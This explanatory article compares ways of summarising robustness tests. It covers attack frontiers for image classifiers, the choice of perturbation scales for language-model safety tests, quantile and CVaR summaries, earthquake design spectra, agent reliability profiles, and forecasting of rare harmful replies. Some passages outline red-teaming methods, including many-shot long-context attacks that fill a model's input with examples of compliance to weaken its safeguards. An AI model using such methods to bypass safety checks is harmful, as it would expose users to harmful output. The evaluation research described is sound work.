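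AutoAttack still reports robust accuracy at one budget, and it doesn't show how much lower a wider set of attacks could push that accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) try to fix both problems in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They build on a measure from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks.

### An attack frontier for three images

The method starts by recording, for each image, the size of the smallest change with which an attack caused an error. Suppose two attacks produce these sizes on three images that the classifier labels correctly when they are clean:

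| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Write d(x) for the size recorded for image x. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε.

An image that the classifier gets wrong without any change has d(x) = 0, so it counts as a failure at every budget. The last column of the table gives the attack frontier, the curve obtained by taking the best attack for each image:

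| Budget ε | Attack A | Attack B | Attack frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 2, each attack alone leaves a different pair of the three images correctly classified, so only image 3 survives both. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calls the combined curve an "empirical lower envelope curve". It has to be computed by taking the worse result for each image before averaging, which gives 33% here. Taking the lower of the two attack curves at each budget, as the name could suggest, would give 67%. The results differ for the same reason that the per-item worst case can be lower than the worst-condition score.

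### Scoring an attack by the area above the frontier

A strong attack causes errors with small changes, so its curve falls quickly and leaves little area beneath it. Scionis and colleagues measure this area from zero to ε_min, the budget at which the frontier reaches 0%:

area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min.

The area is the average size of the smallest successful change, with any size above ε_min counted as ε_min. In the example, ε_min is 3, so attack A has an area of (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.33, attack B has (3 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.67, and the frontier has (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.

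The attack optimality index compares each attack with the frontier:

index(a) = (ρ(0) × ε_min − area(a)) / (ρ(0) × ε_min − area(frontier)).

An attack that never succeeds within the range has an area of ρ(0) × ε_min, which is 3 here. Attack A therefore scores (3 − 2.33)/(3 − 2), or 67%, and attack B scores 33%. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller change for each image scores 100%. The index takes the minimum over attacks and then averages over budgets, so two attacks can have the same index even if one works better at small budgets and the other at large ones.

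Cinà and colleagues used this measure to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine classifiers, with at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute its output or backward to compute the gradient. No attack averaged 100% across the classifiers. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the best one scored 93.2%.

The comparison also showed that an attack's score can depend heavily on its implementation. One well-known attack scored 90.9% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in another library. The second version started each search five times instead of once, so it ran out of queries before it had tried smaller changes. An evaluator who used that version could have concluded that the classifier was robust when the search was badly configured.

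### Dividing a limited number of queries among attacks

Finding the frontier requires running every attack in the pool at full length, which takes too much compute for routine testing. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for a combination of attacks that comes close to the frontier with less compute. Their pool has seven search methods, each with variants that start from random points or aim for a particular wrong label. They limited each run to 1,000 queries.

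They first ran the whole pool on 17 classifiers and recorded the smallest change found so far after every 10 queries. With these records they could work out the result of any division of queries without running the attacks again. They then built up the combination in steps:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each permitted increase in one attack's allocation, calculate how much the optimality index would rise, averaged over the 17 classifiers.
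3. Divide this gain by the number of queries added.
4. Make the increase with the largest gain per query, and repeat until the budget runs out or no increase helps.

Suppose 100 more queries for one attack would raise the average index by 0.5 points, and 400 more for another would raise it by 1.2. The procedure picks the first, because its gain per hundred queries is 0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the second. Considering only one step at a time may miss a better combination, but checking every possible division of queries among the attacks would take far too long.

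The resulting divisions are uneven. Under ℓ0, 3,200 of the 4,000 queries went to one method, most of them for runs from random starting points, and the remaining 800 were split between two other methods. An equal split would have used many queries on attacks that add little.

The procedure produced combinations with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries per image and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

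### Results on 13 held-out defences

The test used 30 defences (classifiers built to resist perturbations), 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The researchers built their combinations on 17 defences and held out the other 13. The average optimality index on the held-out 13 was within 0.4 points of the average on the 17, so the division of queries carried over to defences not used to choose it.

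They then compared the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on both the optimality index for the whole curve and robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

| Norm | Defences where the combination at least matched AutoAttack, whole curve | Same, at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's, at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
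| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. By this measure, the new attack combinations did best under ℓ2. For one ImageNet defence, they reduced robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the most heavily studied norm, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at its usual budget.

The whole-curve comparison slightly favours the new method, for two reasons that don't apply to the comparison at the usual budget. First, the new method's combinations come from the same pool that defines the frontier, while AutoAttack is outside that pool. Second, AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

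The new combinations also used more computation. AutoAttack needed 192 to 7,006 queries per image on the held-out defences, depending on how robust they were. Under ℓ2, however, the 4,000-query combination already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences at the usual budget.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

The argument for curves rests more on how rankings change with the budget, which a leaderboard at one budget would not show. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Over that range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

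A shift of five places can come from a small difference in score. At the usual ℓ2 budget, seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences had robust accuracies between 62% and 67% in the 12,000-query test, so one whose accuracy fell slightly faster could drop below several others.

Some reversals are large, though. At that budget, one defence had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another had 58.9%, but their curves crossed at larger budgets, where the second had higher robust accuracy. A buyer should prefer the first defence if they expect only small perturbations, but may prefer the second if they expect large ones.

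### The defence frontier

To rank defences without choosing a budget, the researchers found the smallest change to each image that fooled each defence, then kept the largest of these values for each image. The resulting curve, called the defence frontier, describes a hypothetical classifier that is as robust on every image as the best defence for that image.

Suppose the smallest changes for three images are 1, 2 and 3 for one defence and 3, 1 and 1 for another. The defence frontier takes the larger value for each image, giving 3, 2 and 3. The defence optimality index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the frontier, which equals the defence's average change size divided by the frontier's. The first defence scores 6/8, or 75%, and the second scores 5/8, or 63%.

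The index avoids picking one budget, but it still weights the budgets because it is based on an average size. An image that resists a very large change can offset several that fail under small ones. Of the two defences with crossing curves, the one that trailed by 11 points at the usual budget has the slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. Readers can see this trade-off in the curves but not in the index.

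Evaluators also still have to choose a norm, and that choice can matter more than the budget. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under ℓ∞, the norm its developers trained it on, ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Each curve therefore describes robustness to only one kind of disturbance, and a defence needs a separate curve for each kind that matters.

### A frontier relative to its pool of attacks

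More queries can only lower a measured robustness curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, without running the remaining 8,000 queries. This decision is sound as long as the agreed test is 12,000 queries with the same attacks. It doesn't prove that the new defence is truly less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve below the new one's.

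Extra queries can raise or lower the defence index, because the index is a ratio of the defence's area to the frontier's and extra queries lower both. Under ℓ0, as the budget grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, one CIFAR-10 defence rose from 59.8% to 63.4% and another fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, which reversed their order. But in six of the eight combinations of norm and image set, the ranking was the same at all three budgets.

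The attacks missing from the pool matter more than the number of queries. Every attack in this pool uses gradients, so a defence whose gradients give no useful direction can look robust when it isn't. The error might be large, since AutoAttack reduced the classifier to 18.5% but none of the three gradient-based attacks alone could bring it below 32%. The researchers accept this limit and note that attacks without gradients could be added, because the method needs only the smallest change found for each image. An attack frontier shows how well a defence holds up against a stated pool, and the defence may still fail against attacks outside it.

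### Whether language tests have a scale of disturbance

The curve for image classifiers depends on limiting the size of the disturbance so that the correct answer stays the same. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after small changes to its pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that safety tests of language models have no meaningful limit of this kind. A harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input to measure distance from. Researchers therefore let attackers write anything, including role-play and long conversations.

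In ordinary question-answering, larger edits don't reliably do more damage, although an evaluator could measure an edit's size by counting the characters changed from the original wording. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos and other small edits did more harm than complete paraphrases, which sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared several kinds of text disturbance and found that their order of severity depended on the measure used and was only partly consistent across models.

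Some evaluators construct their own scale. *ReliabilityBench* uses one for each of its three kinds of condition, so it describes an agent's reliability as a surface over runs, rewording and tool faults. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% as the rewording level rose from 0 to 0.2. This level is a weighted sum of the kinds of change applied, with weights chosen by the benchmark's author. The formal definition places paraphrasing at level 0.3, but the experiments apply it at 0.2, so the levels are more like labels for bundles of changes than measured amounts. The fault axis has a firmer basis because it tracks the chance that a tool call goes wrong. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 lowered a simple agent's score by 7.5 points and lowered the score of a more complex agent, which reflects on its own failures, by 10 points.

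A constructed scale may not produce a falling curve. *RobustExplain* (2026), a test of language models that explain recommendations, has five levels of severity for each kind of disturbance. As noise increased, the robustness scores were 0.538, 0.535, 0.527, 0.519 and 0.526, so the models did slightly better at level five than at level four. This can't happen with an image budget, because a budget of 8/255 includes every perturbation that fits within 4/255. If each level is a separate condition, the evaluator can get a falling curve by taking the worst result up to each level, but must still justify the order of the levels.

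The number of attempts avoids this problem, since the first ten attempts are always part of the first hundred. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed limiting attackers by the number of times they may run the model. It argued that people don't usually check a model's input, so attackers gain little by keeping a change small, whereas computation costs them money. Llama 2 70B's worst score, which fell as the number of wordings grew, already forms a curve of this type. Forecasters extend such curves to numbers of attempts that nobody has run.

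However, some attempts apply more pressure than others. Rando and colleagues point out that human experts often found worse failures than automated searches did, so a hundred attempts by an expert and a hundred random rewordings may give very different curves. Evaluators would have to state the method as well as the number of attempts, just as image researchers state the pool of attacks as well as the number of queries.

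Context length, the amount of text given to the model, is another possible measure of disturbance, with tokens as its natural unit. Rando and colleagues cite studies in which long inputs weakened a model's safeguards. An attacker allowed 100,000 tokens can also use fewer, so the worst result can't improve as the limit rises. But filling the context with an ordinary novel is a very different test from filling it with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, even if both are 100,000 tokens long. A curve over context length therefore needs a fixed rule for what text to use.

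## The case for averages, quantiles and profiles instead of the maximum

Many critics of worst-case scores accept that a single average hides too much but object to replacing it with a single extreme value. In the examples below, higher scores are better, so the worst case is the minimum.

Suppose a system answers the same test questions under ten wordings of its instructions. Its percentages of correct answers are 92, 91, 90, 90, 89, 88, 88, 87, 85 and 40. Each of these summaries answers a different question:

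| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 92 | How well can the system do once someone has found the best of these wordings? |
| Median | 88.5 | What score do half of the wordings reach? |
| Mean | 84 | What score should someone expect from one of the wordings picked at random? |
| Mean of the worst two | 62.5 | How well does the system do, on average, in the worst fifth of the wordings? |
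| Minimum | 40 | What is the lowest score under any of the ten? |

The mean is lower than nine of the ten scores, because the one bad wording pulls it down by about five points.

### Four objections to the worst score

The minimum depends on a single observation. If a second run under the worst wording gave 60 instead of 40, the minimum would rise by 20 points, the mean by two and the median not at all. A very low score may also be partly due to bad luck or faulty grading. Luck matters because the lowest of several noisy results tends to understate the true one (winner's bias). For an example of faulty grading, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models with five prompts on school science questions. One prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but the scorer read only the first character of the reply. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 10.4% with that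 prompt and averaged 89.7% with the other four. When the researchers had the model add a final answer letter to the same reasoning, it scored 89.6%. The faulty result would have set the minimum and cut the mean to 74%, while the median would still have been one of the four sound scores.

As the results for Llama 2 70B showed, the minimum also falls as the evaluator tries more conditions. An evaluator who ran only five of the ten wordings, chosen at random, would miss the bad one half the time and report a minimum of 85 or more. Across all choices of five, the minimum averages 63, against 40 for the full list. The mean averages 84 in both cases, so evaluators with lists of different lengths can compare means more safely.

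Another objection is that the minimum doesn't depend on how common the worst condition is. If 1% of users write the bad wording and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, users' average score is 88.4. If half of users write it, the average falls to 64.4, but the minimum is still 40.

The last objection is specific to envelopes. The per-item worst case can combine failures from different wordings, but an operator who uses one system prompt for every customer will never see those failures together. Earthquake engineers have had the same dispute about one of their envelopes.

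### Peaks from different earthquakes

The response spectrum of a recorded earthquake shows the peak response of oscillators with different natural periods. For future earthquakes, designers commonly use a uniform hazard spectrum. An engineer calculates, separately for each period, the peak acceleration that shaking at the site has, for example, a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years, then joins the results into one curve.

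Baker (2011), in *Conditional Mean Spectrum*, argues that a single earthquake is unlikely to produce such a curve. At a site in Riverside, California, the curve reaches 0.89g at a period of one second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The earthquakes that would cause shaking this strong have an average magnitude of 7.03 and an average distance of 12.2 km. Earthquakes of that size and distance usually shake the site much less, since 0.89g is about two standard deviations above their typical value on a logarithmic scale.

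Shaking that is unusually strong at one period is rarely as unusual at the others. Among 20 real records from similar earthquakes, Baker found one that reached about 0.89g at a period of one second. That record was 2.3 standard deviations above the typical value at one second, but only 1.2 above at 0.2 seconds and 1.4 above at two seconds. The uniform hazard spectrum combines different earthquakes, and it also assumes exceptional shaking at every period at once. Baker considers the second effect larger in many cases.

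The conditional mean spectrum, Baker's remedy, starts from one period and asks what shaking to expect at the others:

1. Choose the period T\* that matters most for the building, and find the target acceleration there, along with the magnitude and distance of the earthquakes likely to cause it.
2. For such an earthquake, predict the mean μ(T) and standard deviation σ(T) of the logarithm of acceleration at every period T.
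3. Calculate ε, the number of standard deviations by which the target exceeds the mean at T\*.
4. Multiply ε by ρ(T, T\*), the correlation between these deviations at the two periods, and convert the result back to an acceleration.

As a formula,

ln(acceleration at T) = μ(T) + ρ(T, T\*) × ε × σ(T).

At Riverside, ε is about 2. The correlation with the one-second period is 0.75 at two seconds, so the expected shaking there is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. At 0.2 seconds the correlation is 0.44, and the expected shaking is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. The uniform hazard spectrum is close to two standard deviations above the mean at every period.

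The difference can affect engineering decisions. Hashash, Abrahamson and colleagues, in *Conditional Mean Spectra in Site-Specific Seismic Hazard Evaluation for a Major River*, studied a Mississippi crossing near St. Louis, where small nearby earthquakes dominate the hazard at short periods and large distant ones dominate it at long periods. Ground motions based on the uniform hazard spectrum led to predictions of widespread liquefaction (shaken soil behaving like a liquid) that conflicted with the historical and geological record. Somerville, Skarlatoudis and Thio also find that the uniform hazard spectrum is large over an unrealistically broad range of periods when the chosen probability is low. Zentner, a researcher at the French utility EDF, writes that nuclear engineers nevertheless use the spectrum directly to set the seismic load, and calls the practice conservative.

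Baker's method starts from one period, but a building may be sensitive to several. In *Rational Design Spectra for Structural Reliability Assessment Using the Response Spectrum Method*, Loth and Baker (2015) analysed a simplified building with two important periods. The response with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years was 1.14 on their scale, but a conditional mean spectrum based on the longer period gave 1.05, about 8% too low. When the important period is unknown, they advise calculating several such spectra and designing for the largest response. Loth and Baker (2013) acknowledged that this takes more work than using a single uniform hazard spectrum.

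So the remedy can still end in a maximum, but one taken over sets of values that could plausibly occur together. The worst-condition score also meets this requirement, because it is the average under one wording that an operator could deploy. It is easier to obtain than its engineering counterpart, since an evaluator with a full score matrix can compare the column averages without estimating correlations. The engineers' objection therefore applies to the per-item worst case when someone reads it as a forecast for one fixed deployment, but not to the worst-condition score.

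### Means and best scores over many prompts

The main alternatives for language models date from 2024. The models in those studies are now old, but the definitions are still useful. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. They argue that the right summary depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and define three:

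- Best score: the model's average over test items under its best instruction.
- Average score: the mean of these averages over all instructions.
- Combined score: best × (1 − (best − average)), with scores written as fractions.

The best score suits a developer who is building one application and can fix the instruction in advance. Because the best of many results may be partly luck, the researchers advise checking the chosen instruction on new items. They recommend the average to developers who present a new model, partly because it reduces the effect of outliers. The combined score is meant for products such as general chatbots, which need good peak performance and must also handle instructions written by users.

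The choice of summary can change the verdict on a model. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B shared first place with a best score of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15, and their combined scores are 0.32 and 0.30. For the list of ten scores above, however, the combined score is 0.92 × (1 − 0.08), or about 85%, which barely reflects the wording that scored 40.

Averages are also fairly robust to mistakes in the list of instructions. About 10% of the automatic paraphrases on one benchmark and 16% on another failed a manual check, but removing them barely changed how the models ranked on the average, best or combined score, except on one task. The researchers didn't test the minimum, which would probably be more affected by these errors, since a garbled instruction is more likely to produce a model's lowest score than its highest.

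The best score can mislead when developers choose which prompt to publish. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Most models' published scores tended to be above the median for these prompts, though some were far below it. Mizrahi and colleagues had seen something similar in four OpenAI models, where the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

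Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that a model could climb the ranking when it was given its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, and one rose from fifth to third. When they also gave the competitors their worst prompts, every model could come first, including the one that was normally last. The second test gives an upper limit on manipulation, because contributors to a public leaderboard can't set each other's prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend publishing the distribution of scores, or a measure of robustness, next to any single figure.

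Karmakar and Chatterjee report the spread between each model's best and worst prompts. On a test of film-review sentiment, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral 7B, which is almost twice the size. They left out the prompt with the grading fault when they calculated spreads. This was sensible, but it also shows how much a measure based on two extremes depends on which conditions the evaluator keeps.

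### Quantiles from a few evaluations

A low quantile describes the low end of a distribution without relying on the lowest score alone. The 5% quantile over prompts is the smallest score such that at least 5% of prompts score no higher. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues suggested reading the 5% quantile as what a user with no skill in writing prompts might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert might achieve.

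Estimating a low quantile takes many prompts. With ten scores, the 5% quantile is the minimum, 40. With 100 prompts, it is the fifth-lowest score, so a single outlier no longer determines it. But a full test with 100 prompts takes 100 times as many runs as a test with one.

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, fills in most of the score matrix by estimation. It runs a small share of the combinations of prompt and question, chosen so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

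P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ measures how well the prompt works and β how hard the question is. For each prompt, the method averages the observed results with the predicted chances for the missing ones, then takes quantiles of these averages. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the researchers estimated the quantiles for 100 prompts at the cost of two ordinary evaluations, or 2% of the full table.

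The formula implies that a better prompt is better for every question. Sadrieh's results contradict this, since a ranking of prompts lost on average about half of the item-level variation. Such differences may partly cancel when the method averages over questions, so its estimate for a whole prompt can still be good. But the method is a poor way to find the prompt that makes a system fail a particular question. Even exact quantiles of prompt averages would miss such failures. If a system fails a different quarter of the questions under each prompt, every prompt averages 75%, and so every quantile is 75%.

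Not all of the 2026 studies of multiple prompts use the estimation step. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran every prompt on every task, which is practical for embedding models with at most 0.6 billion parameters. Estimation is more useful for a large model or an agent, where each run is expensive.

### Averages over the worst part of a distribution

The mean of the worst k scores lies between the minimum and the mean. For the ten wordings, it is 84 when k is 10 (the mean), 77.6 when k is 5, 62.5 when k is 2 and 40 when k is 1 (the minimum). A small k greater than 1 keeps the focus on failures while using more than one observation.

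Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, applies the same idea to shares of use instead of counts of conditions. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, separate a loss, which scores one reply, from a risk, which summarises the losses over a whole population. If Q(β) is the β quantile of the losses, then Q(β) is also the value at risk at level β. Conditional value at risk is the average loss beyond that point:

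CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(u) du, from β to 1.

Subtracting the ten scores from 100 turns them into losses of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 15 and 60. With equal weights, the value at risk at 80% is 13. The conditional value at risk is the average of 15 and 60, or 37.5, which corresponds to a score of 62.5. If the worst loss were 100, the value at risk would still be 13, but the conditional value at risk would rise to 57.5.

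Conditional value at risk can also weight each condition by how common it is. If the wording that scored 40 accounts for 1% of use and the others for 11% each, the worst fifth of use consists of 1% at 40, 11% at 85 and 8% at 87. The average over that fifth is 83.6 instead of 62.5.

Zollo and colleagues use these measures to choose prompts with a statistical guarantee. The operator sets a limit on the risk and an acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong, then runs each candidate prompt on a sample of user queries. The method calculates an upper bound on each prompt's true risk and keeps only the prompts whose bound is below the limit. The operator can then pick the most helpful of these.

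In their example, an organisation combines five system prompts with five sample exchanges to get 25 candidate prompts. It wants 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of a toxicity score is no higher than 0.125. A prompt with a sample 80th percentile of 0.12 might not qualify, because the bound has to allow for the sample being unrepresentative.

The size of this allowance is easiest to see for a mean. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

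true mean ≤ observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of queries. With 1,000 queries and δ at 5%, the added margin is 0.039. To cover all 25 candidates at once, the organisation could divide the 5% equally among them, which widens the margin to 0.056. For conditional value at risk, the method first bounds the whole quantile function and then averages the part beyond β.

The guarantee requires the sample queries to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Zollo and colleagues relax this for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the expected loss for a given input stays the same. A hospital could, for example, combine graded summaries of another hospital's notes with ungraded notes of its own, but it would still need a sample of the notes its system will summarize.

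### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues replace the single number with a profile of four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics. They derived these from a survey of how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
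| Consistency | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
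| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means success 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
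| Safety | Harm | One minus the average severity in tasks where it broke a rule |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested them on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They also used the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier work had found errors in the rest. In addition to the five repeated runs, the researchers wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, and GPT-4o judged whether they had broken any rules.

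Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the structured tools of *τ-bench* make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure. Paraphrasing the instructions also hurt results more on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run a different search.

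The separate metrics show what changed. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but often took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, so on GAIA an agent could estimate its overall success rate without knowing which tasks it would fail. Recent models broke fewer rules on *τ-bench*, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

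To compare agents, Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, with equal weights. Robustness is the average of three metrics. The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but excludes deliberate attacks, so no attacker is targeting the weakest of the three robustness metrics. The researchers describe equal weighting as a default that can be changed, and advise users to look at the individual metrics too. This advice matters because an agent that scores 1.0 for faults, 1.0 for environment and 0.7 for prompts gets 0.9 for robustness, which makes a serious weakness with paraphrases look mild.

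The researchers leave safety out of the overall average because violations are rare and extreme. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would score 0.99 for safety. Averaged with three scores of 0.80, this would raise the overall score to 0.85. They therefore set a separate hard constraint that safety must not decline.

Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is also an average. The share of tasks with a violation is multiplied by the average severity of those violations, and the result is subtracted from one. An agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as the agent that causes a catastrophe in 1%. The two agents differ in their compliance and harm scores, which are 0.96 and 0.75 for the first and 0.99 and 0 for the second. This profile still uses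 a maximum, because the harm score counts only the most severe violation in each task so that many small errors don't outweigh one grave error.

### Unknown weights and conditions chosen by an adversary

Evaluators who prefer the worst score reply that an average needs weights, and nobody knows the right ones. Rabanser and colleagues concede this in an appendix. Classical reliability engineering assumes a known distribution of demands, but an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so equal weights are a convention.

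Researchers also choose which conditions to include. *Evalita-LLM*, an Italian benchmark by Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025), runs every task with several prompts because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. During development, the team discarded any prompt that none of its trial models understood well. This is reasonable for comparing skills, but the resulting average covers only prompts that had already worked for at least one trial model.

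If the weights for the ten wordings are completely unknown, the true average could be anything from 40 to 92, so an evaluator can be sure only of an average of at least 40, the minimum score. Partial knowledge of the weights narrows the range. If no wording accounts for more than half of use, the worst mix is half at 40 and half at 85, which gives 62.5. If none accounts for more than a fifth, the worst mix covers the five lowest scores equally and gives 77.6. In general, the mean of the worst k scores is the lowest possible average when no condition accounts for more than 1/k of use. An evaluator can therefore choose k by estimating the largest share of use that any one condition could have.

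That limit doesn't apply to an adversary, because someone who has found the wording that scores 40 can use it every time, however rare it is among ordinary users, and can share it with others. A guarantee from Prompt Risk Control no longer holds either, because the attacker's queries don't come from the distribution that the operator sampled. The objection about failures that never occur together also no longer applies, since an attacker can use a different wording for each request. Against such an attacker, the per-item worst case is the right way to combine the results.

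## The case for forecasting the worst case beyond the tests that were run

A worst score can only come from a test that someone ran. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Some researchers therefore expect the worst result at the scale of real use to be worse than any seen in testing, and try to forecast by how much.

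Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation out of 10 million. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a test of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain such a failure. The chance of seeing none is about 90%. If each of 2.5 billion daily messages carried the same risk, the model would fail about 250 times a day.

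Developers can't run billions of tests before each release, so forecasters look for a trend in the results they already have, such as the fall in Llama 2 70B's worst score as the number of wordings grew. Pass/fail results don't help much, because if no test fails, there is no trend to extrapolate. The forecaster needs to know how close each query came to causing a failure.

### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

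Because a model's replies vary from run to run, a query that has met with 99 refusals may still get a harmful reply on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query x as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question:

p(x) = P(a response to x shows the behaviour).

Two queries that a model refused in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

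For a deployment of n queries, x₁ to xₙ, Jones and colleagues define three risks:

- Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the queries: max over i of p(xᵢ).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ: P(p(x) > τ).
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response: 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

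Two invented groups of 1,000 queries show how far these can differ:

| Measure | Every query at 0.1% | One query at 63%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency above 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

Both groups are equally likely to produce a failure. A developer could prevent it in the second group by blocking a single query, but blocking any one query in the first group would barely reduce the risk. Worst-query risk is the closest of the three to an envelope because it keeps only the maximum. For the first group, it does not show that a failure is more likely than not.

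### A straight line through the highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk among n queries as Q_p(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For 100,000 queries, this is the threshold for the top 0.001% of queries, which they have to estimate because a test of 1,000 queries is too small to show it.

They start by turning each elicitation probability into a score:

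ψ = −log(−log p).

All logarithms here are natural. For probabilities of one in a million, one in 10,000 and one half, the inner part, −log p, is 13.8, 9.2 and 0.69, and the scores are −2.63, −2.22 and 0.37. A higher score means a higher risk. The score has no upper limit, so a rising line of scores never leads to a probability above 1.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the chance that the highest of m scores is at most x is

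F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. The highest score is at most x only if all m scores are, so a single score is at most x with probability F(x) raised to the power 1/m. The chance S(x) that a single score exceeds x is therefore

S(x) = 1 − exp(−(1/m) × exp(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ (1/m) × exp(−(x − μ)/β),

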